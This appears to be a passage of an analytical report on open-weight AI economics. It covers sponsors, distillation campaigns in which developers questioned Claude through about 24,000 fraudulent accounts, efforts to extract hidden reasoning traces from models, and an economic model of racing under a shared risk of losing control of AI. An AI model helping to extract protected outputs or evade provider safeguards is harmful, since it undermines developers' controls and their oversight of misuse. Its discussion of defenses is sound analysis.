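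Epoch AI points out that if most research spending goes on finding out what works, a follower that learns this from the leader can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on computing for a new model, with $900 million for experiments and $100 million for the final training run, the same proportions as at OpenAI in 2024. A follower that learns enough from research papers and the leader's product to skip two-thirds of the experiments spends $400 million. If costs triple for the next generation, the follower then needs $1.2 billion, and by then its first model is out of date.

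The follower in this example pays 40 percent of what the leader paid, compared with 0.3 percent for the generic maker. The 40 percent is invented, and the real figure could be much lower, especially if the follower trains on the leader's answers. But even cheap copies add up to a large expense when the developer has to make a new one every few months and gives each one away.

Running a free model costs money too. Suppose a server with eight chips rents for $16 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second across all users, or 7.2 million an hour. Each million tokens then costs the hosting company $2.22, or $4.44 if the server is busy only half the time. Competition among hosts can push the price down toward that cost, but a host that charges less will lose money.

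The price floor rises when chips are scarce. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on short-term computing, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. A small hosting company that rents chips at short notice is likely to face high prices too, and Moonshot itself ran short of capacity for Kimi K3. A closed developer with cheap long-term contracts could therefore match a host's price for an equally good free model and still make a profit. In the earlier example, a host charged $6 per million tokens for a model that cost the closed developer $5 to run. If a shortage raised the host's price to $9, the developer could earn $4 per million tokens rather than $1.

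### Why sponsors pay

Since hosts can sell an open model without paying its developer, a developer that publishes weights usually needs another reason to spend the money. Many of these developers sell complements to AI models. Alibaba rents out computers, and Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron open models, sells chips. Suppose Nvidia spends $500 million a year on free models and keeps 70 cents of every dollar of extra chip sales. It would break even if the models led customers to buy about $714 million more in chips a year, which is less than half a percent of its annual sales of over $200 billion.

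A sponsor like Nvidia has no reason to want a slower race. Nvidia sells chips to people who run free models, but it also sells them to the closed developers, whose spending commitments are enormous. It gains if free models spread AI to more users and if OpenAI and Anthropic keep building bigger models. IBM was in a different position when it paid for work on Linux, because its customers needed one adequate operating system and had little use for a contest to build ever more powerful ones.

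Prestige matters most to developers that few customers know. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and funded it with profits from his hedge fund, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company lost nothing by publishing its work, and that openness earned it respect and helped it attract talent. Open weights also help Chinese developers win users abroad. A European bank may refuse to send its customers' data to a company in China but agree to run that company's model on its own computers. Some of those users may later pay for support or a more advanced version.

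Governments also pay for some models. In March 2025 the Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu, raised 1 billion yuan, about $140 million, from investors that included funds backed by the city of Hangzhou. Alderson suspects that the Chinese state subsidizes its open developers, perhaps heavily, but gives no figures. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a fully open model, in September 2025. A government that doesn't want to depend on American suppliers may keep paying even if a model never makes money, as China did with the memory maker CXMT.

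A sponsor may also want to weaken a rival. Suppose the sponsor earns $100 million a year from its model, while the leading company earns $10 billion. If the sponsor gives its model away and the leader loses 5 percent of its sales as a result, the sponsor gives up $100 million and the leader loses $500 million. But the sponsor doesn't receive the $500 million. It benefits only if a poorer rival helps its main business, and every other company trailing the leader gets the same benefit for free. This motive is therefore more plausible for a giant such as Meta than for a small developer that needs the $100 million.

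Open developers with motives like these can keep going where the theory of Aghion and colleagues predicts they would lose interest. A sponsor with a profitable complement or government money can keep up the pressure on closed developers for years without earning anything from the models. The supply of free models then depends on the sponsor's other interests, which can change quickly.

### How the supply of free models could stop

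Meta is the clearest example of a sponsor withdrawing. Businesses that had built products on Llama had no new flagship to move to for about 16 months, between the release of Llama 4 in April 2025 and Meta's return to open weights in August 2026. Closed developers went through many generations in that time. These businesses could switch to Chinese models, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all released strong ones during the gap. Meta's withdrawal therefore did not end the supply of free models, but it left the world more dependent on developers in China.

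Those developers have become more restrictive too. Alibaba keeps some models for its own paid service, which avoids competition from other hosts. Moonshot requires companies that use Kimi K2.6 to display its name if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The French developer Mistral has also placed conditions on commercial use. Alderson sees a general trend toward tighter terms, except at DeepSeek, which made its license more permissive.

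Having to display a name does not raise anyone's costs much. A license that required hosts to pay the developer would matter more. If Moonshot charged a 20 percent royalty, for example, a host that now charges $6 would have to charge $7.50 to keep $6 after the royalty. The royalty would help Moonshot pay for its next model and give closed developers room to charge more.

Commercial pressure could push more developers to close their models. Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their shareholders may eventually want profits as well as prestige. A developer also has more to gain from closing its model once it catches up with the frontier, because it could then charge what the leaders charge. Few people would pay a high price for a model that is six months behind, so giving it away sacrifices little revenue.

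The Chinese government could also restrict releases. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Exports of new open-source technology would go through a simplified licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

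The exemption protects models that people have already downloaded, which the government could hardly recall. The effect on new models depends on how quickly officials grant the simplified licenses and whether they refuse any. A model that is four months behind the frontier when it is ready will be six months behind at release if approval takes two months. Refusals would have a larger effect, because Chinese developers have released most of the strongest open models.

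If every sponsor stopped funding new open models, the existing ones would remain free but fall further behind. After a year without a new release, an open model that had been four months behind the frontier would be 16 months behind. Generic drugs are much less vulnerable to this. If every maker of generic ibuprofen closed, another company could start making the same tablet, and it would work as well as it does now.

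Alderson borrows his point about price pressure from the theory of contestable markets, in which the possibility of a new competitor keeps prices down. He acknowledges that the theory assumes a newcomer can enter and leave without losing much money, which is far from true of training a frontier model. If the current sponsors gave up, high prices alone might not bring in new ones quickly.

He worries that three large Western developers and a few Chinese ones might then share the market, and that China might merge its developers into one or two, as it did with its train makers. He also considers a more hopeful outcome in which faster hardware makes it easier to train a model that is good enough for most purposes. New sponsors could then keep translation and routine customer service cheap. But their models would not substitute for the best ones, and closed developers would still compete for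 the customers who need those.

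## Copying a leading model by training on its answers

An open developer with access to a leading model can train its own model on the leader's answers, a method called distillation. This lets it reach a similar level for less money, because it doesn't have to discover everything itself. US officials think distillation is the main reason Chinese models have come so close to American ones. If they're right, open models would fall further behind once the leaders found a way to prevent distillation.

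### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Suppose a developer wants the student to get better at fixing software. The developer first collects thousands of faulty programs and asks the teacher to repair each one. It then discards the bad answers, for instance by running the repaired programs to see which work. Finally, it trains the student on the remaining answers, adjusting the student's weights to make it more likely to write what the teacher wrote, word by word.

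Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had the cheaper GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then further trained an Alibaba model on these examples. The example comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

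Distillation once had a narrower meaning. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues trained a student model to match the probability that a teacher model gave to each possible answer. Customers of a closed model can't do this because they don't see the probabilities, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* They have to train their own models on the text alone.

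A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes its successful approaches more likely. The teacher may generate new tasks for the student or grade its attempts.

Distillation saves computing power because finding a good answer is often much harder than learning from one. A model that solves a difficult problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about that many attempts to produce one success to learn from. If a teacher model solves the problem half the time, asking it twice is usually enough. The developer can then reuse the answer in later training. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the main attraction for companies short of chips. Distillation also lets the developer skip many of the experiments that the leader needed to find a training method that worked, but the developer still has to train a capable base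 model first.

The gains can be large. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved 3 percent of the problems on a grade-school math test after training on questions and final answers. After training on worked solutions from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, it solved 52 to 55 percent. On competition problems, however, worked solutions raised its score from 11 percent to only 12 to 16 percent. A larger model might have learned more from them.

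### The February 2026 allegations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms of service forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers without permission.

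| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Skills that Anthropic says it wanted to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | About 79% | Programming and using software tools with little supervision |
| **Moonshot** | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Reasoning through long tasks, programming, data analysis, operating a computer and interpreting images |
| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning, grading answers, and answering political questions in ways that Chinese censors would accept |

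Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI and Google reported similar activity that month. In September, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of running part of another campaign, but it offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic has also accused Z.ai of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models.

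Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train Kimi K3. Taboga points out that K3 did best in the areas Moonshot had asked Claude about, but calls the claims contested and notes that no court has ruled on them. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

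Other critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. American developers trained their models on text from the internet, often without permission, and are still fighting copyright lawsuits over it. Elon Musk, founder of the rival developer xAI, said Anthropic was itself guilty of stealing training data. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) replies that the distillers used fake accounts to get around explicit restrictions, and that US courts can hold American companies liable for copyright infringement.

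### How much of the short lag distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, including better engineering, algorithms and data. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation narrows the gap but cannot bring Chinese developers level with the frontier. All of these sources have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, wants tighter chip controls, and Chinese developers' success is weaker evidence that those controls have failed if it depends on American models.

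Lambert estimated how much data the three companies had collected. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. By comparison, he and his colleagues used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to train their own open model, Olmo 3. He concluded that the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could noticeably improve a model, but that DeepSeek had collected too little to matter.

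On the same assumptions, DeepSeek collected at most about 4 billion tokens, so Claude's answers can't explain much of DeepSeek's success. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and OpenAI says DeepSeek also distilled OpenAI's models.

Six days before the allegations, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that constant distillation accounted for a large part of open developers' ability to keep up, but that it was becoming less important as they relied more on reinforcement learning. After the allegations, he wrote that he would not call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese models' abilities. He also warned that a teacher model's answers sometimes make a student model worse, so developers need considerable skill to use them well.

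*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, likewise argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Zyphra distills other companies' models too. The researcher suggests that Chinese developers could hire experts to write similar answers, though this would be slower and much more expensive.

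None of these sources estimates how many months distillation shortens the lag by, and Just Security acknowledges that the benefit is hard to measure from outside. A better test began in autumn 2026, when the leading American developers made their models much harder to distill. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers were collecting 90 to 99 percent less data. If distillation is the main reason the lag is short, the lag should now grow.

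There are some signs that better defenses against distillation might slow developers that rely on it. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that these defenses were partly to blame, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On November 23 Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times its size.

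Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on November 4, was only about two months behind the frontier. But Moonshot could have collected data for it before the new defenses took effect. New American limits on computing power also began in November, which will make it hard to tell how much of any later delay comes from losing distilled data.

### Why imitation falls short on long tasks

Taboga gives two reasons to doubt that a developer can copy a model just by questioning it. The first is that an imitator's mistakes add up over a long task. The imitator has learned from examples of the original model doing the work well, so once it makes a mistake that the original would not have made, it is in a situation that its training examples don't cover.

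Let *ε* be the chance that the student departs from what the teacher would have done at any one step, and let *T* be the number of steps. If each step is independent of the others, the chance of at least one departure is

1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵀ

If *ε* is 1 percent, a 10-step task goes off course about 10 percent of the time, and a 100-step task about 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A 500-step task is almost certain to go off course.

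A mistake doesn't ruin the task if the student can recover from it. If the student corrected nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected one over 100 steps would fall from 63 percent to about 10 percent. Reinforcement learning teaches this kind of recovery because the model practices on the situations that its own mistakes create. Another model's answers can't replace that practice. Lambert notes that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating the student's own attempts, so a developer with few chips remains at a disadvantage.

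The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 lagged further on long simulated attacks than on short hacking tasks. That result fits this account, though the institute did not examine whether distillation caused the difference.

Taboga's second reason is that developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning. Many models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply. These steps are the most useful part of the output for training a student model, but customers often see only a summary or nothing at all.

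Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it, according to 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The first scored 80.4 percent on a test of fixing real software faults, and the second scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the full reasoning therefore made copying less effective, but the student trained on summaries still did well. The high scores also suggest that imitation can work for tasks with quite a few steps, at least when the student is already capable.

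Developers also have to stop people from extracting the hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes the company's defenses. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

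These defenses have drawbacks. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who would have paid for trillions of tokens. Some legitimate customers had to change their software, and the filters occasionally block harmless requests. O'Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when the model is going wrong, especially if it is working unsupervised and could delete something important.

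Anthropic also pointed out that distillers can move to a less protected model, so one developer's defenses achieve little if the others do nothing. A developer that turns distillers away loses their payments, while its competitors share the benefit of slower copying.

### How this differs from copying drugs and Unix

A generic maker also saves money by relying on the originator's expensive clinical trials, but it must legally wait to do so. Apart from any patent protection, a new drug molecule generally gets five years before anyone can apply to sell a generic version, or four if the applicant challenges a patent. AI developers have no comparable period of protection for their models' answers, so a distiller can start the day a model comes out.

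AI also has no counterpart to the bioequivalence test. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 said distilled models seem to match the originals on selected benchmarks but lack their full performance. A customer may discover the difference only on a long, difficult task.

Linux programmers copied the behavior of Unix, much as a distiller copies the behavior of a closed model, but the Linux programmers could work from a public specification. A distiller has no specification of what makes Claude good at programming, so it has to infer this from a huge number of Claude's answers. The leader's own computers produce those answers, so the leader does part of the copier's work.

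OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions. These terms mainly affect the companies that obey them. The investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that Western developers may legally learn from Moonshot's open models but not from GPT or Claude. If Moonshot did learn from Claude, American companies can legally get some of Claude's abilities from a Chinese model.

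### Legal and policy responses

Distillation is not in itself illegal. Just Security doubts that trade-secret law would help much, because it isn't clear that a model's answers count as trade secrets. It considers the US law against unauthorized computer access a better fit, since the distillers used fraudulent accounts. Even under that law, American prosecutors would struggle to bring defendants in China to trial.

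It therefore recommends trade restrictions that tighten in stages. The US Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license before sending them American technology. The president could then stop American cloud companies from renting them computers for training, and finally freeze their assets and cut them off from business with Americans.

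Z.ai's record is a reason to doubt the first step. The department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, and Z.ai later released some of the strongest open models. Just Security itself warns that listed companies can rent chips abroad or set up new subsidiaries.

By December 2026, the US government had done little directly about distillation. In the April memorandum, it criticized the practice and said it wanted to protect fair competition. A research center at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) read the memorandum as an attempt to keep access to AI aligned with American interests. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. But Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over the allegations or issued a comprehensive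 policy.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was still before Congress on November 15, when Hansen (2026) argued in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that it would give American developers more time to make their models safe.

A rule about chips may have a greater effect. Since November 19, the Commerce Department has required licenses in order to limit Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. Distillers still need such chips to train the student model. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and people familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Lambert had argued in February that limiting chips would do far more than limiting distillation, which he thought almost impossible to stop.

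The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction for companies to distill American models in particular, but they give little reason to expect China to ban the practice.

### What copying does to the race

Distillation makes leading less profitable by shortening the time before a free model catches up. In the earlier example, a new model added $29 a month to its developer's margin until an open model matched it. If that took six months without distillation, the developer would earn an extra $174. If distillation cut the time to four months, the developer would earn only $116 extra, slightly less than the $120 the new model would have added over two years with no free rival. On these invented numbers, distillation turns open models from a reason to invest more into a reason to invest slightly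 less. But the shorter lead also means the developer needs another model sooner.

A developer that depends on distillation usually follows the leader rather than overtaking it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that copying rivals' methods or training on their models' answers mainly helps a company with less computing power catch up, and that only better algorithms and data of its own would give it a chance of overtaking the frontier. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers similarly warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

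This could make it less risky for a leader to pause. If it stopped for a year, a follower could keep learning from its existing model and might catch up after about four months. To get ahead, the follower would need its own discoveries. The leader would lose its lead but would not necessarily fall behind. That would somewhat reassure a company that mainly wants to avoid being overtaken, but not one that needs a lead to pay for its research.

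The comfort depends on how much followers rely on distillation. If the two people who spoke to Reuters are right that it is only one factor, Chinese developers might continue past a leader that had stopped. A distilled model can also surpass the model it learned from. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus model, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) disputes the White House's claim that distilled models always fall short, citing the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Epoch AI adds that a company that has caught up by copying is in a better position to overtake the leader later with its own ideas.

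A leader can avoid distillation altogether by not letting outsiders use its best model. It could also offer the model only inside its own products, where it has more control over what customers see. Lambert thought some companies might do this, but no leading developer would soon risk withdrawing the direct access that other businesses build their software on. Anthropic, for example, depends so heavily on recent models that delaying each release by even three months would be very expensive. A developer would accept that loss only if it had a more valuable internal use for the model.

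## What developers gain by being first

The most valuable internal use for a new model may be AI research. A developer that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales, but its staff can use the model to build the next one sooner. Being first can therefore bring faster research and military or political power as well as profit, and cheap substitutes for the previous model reduce those other gains much less than they reduce profit.

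### Profit, faster research and power

The profit from a leading model ends when customers can get something equally good for less, but the research gains last longer. Suppose a new model helps its developer's staff make eight months' worth of discoveries in four months. If a free model then matches the new one, the developer loses its margin but keeps the discoveries, which it is already using to train a better model.

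Drugs and operating systems did little to help their developers make the next one. Ibuprofen's sales paid for research at Boots, as sales of any other product would have, but the drug itself did not help the company's chemists find their next drug. Unix helped a little more, since programmers wrote new versions of it on machines that ran it. But it did not write code for them, and their rivals could buy the same machines.

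In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Texas A&M economist Li Gan shows how an AI lead could grow. The paper follows developers through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability rises from 0 to 100 percent over this period. By the end, a given amount of computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start, because better models do more of the research. Computing power also doubles every six months.

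At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the first half of the progress takes about 15 of those months. The table applies Gan's formula to two developers that are identical except that one started four months later.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Follower's capability |
|---|---|---|
| **8** | 15% | 6% |
| **12** | 29% | 15% |
| **16** | 60% | 29% |
| **18** | 100% | 41% |

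The follower is always four months behind, but the capability gap grows from 9 percentage points to 59. When the leader's AI surpasses human scientists, the follower is less than halfway there, so for four months the leader has abilities that nobody else can match.

Free models reduce this advantage somewhat, because followers can use them for their own research. A follower that can download a model as good as the leader's model from four months ago has much better help than it could build alone. But by then the leader has a better model, which it may not release.

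Military and political power depends on having something an opponent lacks, so the price of a model matters even less. The gains can also outlast the lead. For example, a government that used a four-month lead to break into an opponent's networks could keep the secrets it stole after the opponent caught up.

The danger may also come from within a country. In the August 2025 post that Marginal Revolution reprinted, Sacks wrote that the most likely bad outcome was an alliance between companies and the state to censor and control people. He thought this would be harder with several strong companies than with one. Open models could help by giving people an alternative that no company or government can switch off, but they would protect people less well against a government with a much more capable model.

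### A contest for first place with a shared risk

Gan's main question is how much faster developers go because they are competing. In Gan's model, each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable throughout the takeoff period. It spends 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A developer with a higher research share finishes at an earlier date *T*, but the effect is limited because a slower developer has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the finish only from 18 months to about 22.

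The developers compete for a commercial prize. Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning but does not guarantee it, since customers may switch to a later model. With three developers, the first one's chance is

*p*₁ = e^(−*κT*₁) / (e^(−*κT*₁) + e^(−*κT*₂) + e^(−*κT*₃))

The parameter *κ* (kappa) measures how decisive a head start is. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by e^*κ*. If *κ* is zero, speed makes no difference to who wins the prize, and if it is very large, whoever finishes first almost certainly wins. Gan uses 0.075, so a month's head start improves the odds by about 8 percent and a year's multiplies them by 2.5.

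The developers also share a risk. If any of their systems causes a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of AI, they all lose everything. Gan adds up the monthly risks into a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is about 1.39, so that chance is 25 percent.

Delay gives safety researchers more time. In the model, a year of safety work reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But delay also means spending more months with dangerous systems. The net benefit of a month's delay is *V*, the amount by which it lowers cumulative hazard. In the main version of the model, *V* is larger when developers are going faster.

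Suppose three developers are level. Each will be worth $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and the winner will get a further $300 billion. Since each has a one-in-three chance of winning, each expects $200 billion. If one of them finishes a month earlier than planned, three things change:

- It gets its money a month sooner. At the model's discount rate *r* of 0.25 percent a month, this is worth $0.5 billion.
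- Its chance of winning rises from 33.3 percent to about 35 percent. This is worth $5 billion, or 2.5 percent of what it expected.
- The hazard from its own system rises by *V*. Since it accounts for a third of the total hazard, the total rises by *V*/3, which costs the developer the same percentage of what it expected.

The developer therefore gains 2.75 percent and loses *V*/3. It will keep speeding up until *V* reaches 8.25 percent, where the gain and the loss are equal.

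The general formula follows in the same way. Let *N* be the number of developers and *π* the prize's share of the total value at stake, here 300/600, or 0.5. A month's head start increases a developer's expected value by *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Adding the discount rate and setting the sum equal to the developer's share of the hazard gives

*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

and multiplying by *N* gives

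*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

With three developers, *Nr* is 0.75 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and the other 0.5 comes from each developer ignoring the hazard it imposes on the other two. The contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percentage points. Gan gives the total, 0.25 + 0.5 + 7.5, as about 8.3 percent a month. A racing developer will accept a month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least this much.

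If a rule slowed all the developers equally, somebody would still win the prize and each developer's chance of winning would stay the same. The developers together would also bear all the hazard they created. They would therefore accept a delay whenever *V* was at least 0.25 percent, about one thirty-third of what a racing developer requires. The table shows the effect on the pace.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
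|---|---|---|---|
| **Three developers racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Three developers, with the prize decided by lottery** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **A common rule for all three** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Racing, with a head start half as decisive** | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| **Racing, with a head start twice as decisive** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| **Two developers racing** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
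| **Four developers racing** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop barely a quarter as large as the rule would achieve.

These numbers illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. Nobody has measured *κ*. Gan chose the value that makes three developers race at the assumed speed, so the contest looks very important partly because of how he set up the model.

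If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75, a racing developer requires only a 1.7 percent reduction in hazard to accept a month's delay, and the contest explains less of the difference between racing and a common rule. Below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* produces the assumed speed, because the risk is so low that developers would go faster even if the prize were awarded by lottery. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent, though the researchers were not asked to assume a takeoff at full speed.

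### Why complete openness would slow the race

Without a common rule, Gan's model produces the least racing under complete openness, where every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. All the developers then work from the same frontier. The contest disappears because extra research by one developer makes all of them finish earlier by the same amount, leaving its chance of winning at one in three.

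The developer also no longer ignores the hazard it imposes on others. When it does extra research, the average effort of the three developers rises by a third of that amount. Everyone then finishes sooner and faces more hazard, with both effects a third as large as if all three had done the same extra research. The developer therefore compares *r*/3 with *V*/3 and stops speeding up when *V* = *r*, as it would under the common rule, so the takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18.

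The developers in the model slow down because none of them can get ahead. Lower prices don't cause this result, since the developers' calculations don't include payments from customers.

Real releases fall short of this in three ways. The first is delay. Suppose a developer publishes its findings four months late, keeping a four-month head start over two otherwise equal rivals. Its odds against each rival rise by a factor of e^(0.075 × 4), or about 1.35. Its chance of winning rises from 33 percent to 1.35/3.35, or 40 percent. If the prize is $300 billion, those 7 percentage points are worth about $21 billion.

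Developers also keep some research private. Publishing a model's weights reveals how the model responds but not necessarily how its developer trained it, and the developer may already be working on something better. If private findings can put a developer ahead, it has a reason to speed up again.

Gan's model does not account for published findings reaching foreign rivals. A government that fears another country's military may prefer to keep its developers' findings secret, even if publishing them would make the commercial race less intense. Gan notes that sharing findings only among domestic developers would require some way to exclude foreign developers.

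Today's open-weight releases fall even further short, because they usually come from followers, and Gan's result requires the leaders to publish.

### What cheap models would do in the same contest

Gan does not model prices, but the formula can show what would happen if free models made winning less profitable. Suppose they cut the prize from $300 billion to $100 billion, while each developer is still worth $100 billion regardless of who wins. The prize's share of the total value then falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The reduction in hazard that a racing developer requires falls from 8.3 to 4.5 percent, and its research share falls from 50 to about 8 percent. This strongly supports the calming argument, provided that free models can shrink the prize by two-thirds.

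Free models probably slow the race much less if much of the prize is faster research or power rather than profit on sales. Suppose only half of the $300 billion prize comes from profit on sales, and free models eliminate two-thirds of that half. The prize then falls to $200 billion, and a developer requires a reduction of 6.75 percent.

Free models may also help more developers compete. If a fourth developer joins the contest for the $200 billion prize, the required reduction rises to 8.5 percent, slightly above its original level. With four developers and the $100 billion prize, it would be 5.5 percent. On these invented numbers, cheap models make the race less intense only if they shrink the whole prize or don't bring in new competitors.

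The effect of an extra developer depends on whether it brings additional hazard. The main version of the model assumes it does not, and divides the same total hazard among more developers. If each new developer does add hazard, developers may spend less on capability research as their number grows, but total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

A lead that speeds up research could also make a head start more decisive, which means a higher *κ*. In the model, doubling *κ* pushes developers to the fastest possible pace. Easy switching between AI models would lower *κ*, since the first supplier has less of an advantage when customers can quickly change to another. So how much cheap models matter depends heavily on whether AI speeds up AI research.

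### Evidence that AI speeds up its own development

Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. AI agents at the company now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic says this speeds up development, but acknowledges that AI is not yet capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning designing and building its own successor.

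Writing eight times as much code can speed up progress by much less than eight times. Suppose coding takes half the time in a research project, and AI makes it eight times faster. The project then takes 56 percent as long as before, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, research would only double in speed, because people would still need the same time to choose experiments and interpret the results.

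Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October 2026 share-sale filing as saying that the core of its business plan is to reach recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. If that is Anthropic's view, cheaper open models give it little reason to slow down. Falling profits might even make it more eager to reach the point where its models improve themselves.

In an amended filing on November 2, quoted by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic added two warnings. The first was that it had not promptly noticed a large increase in the speed of its research, and that this could happen again. The second was that it might soon meet a threshold in its safety policy for dramatic progress caused by AI. Anthropic said it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without meaningful human supervision, even if that became possible.

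By November 10, Anthropic believed it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. The statement is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic expects than of what its models can already do. IT之家 points out that skeptics may see such claims as advertising, since companies also use share-sale filings to attract investors. But Anthropic also admitted that it had overlooked a speed-up, which is not very flattering for a company that stresses safety.

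METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This is stronger evidence because it comes from outsiders. Anthropic's redactions also suggest that it thinks knowing how to speed up research is worth protecting.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has released the company's record of log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The scores are for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent, and a score of 0.76 means 47 percent. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers common safety measures more urgent.

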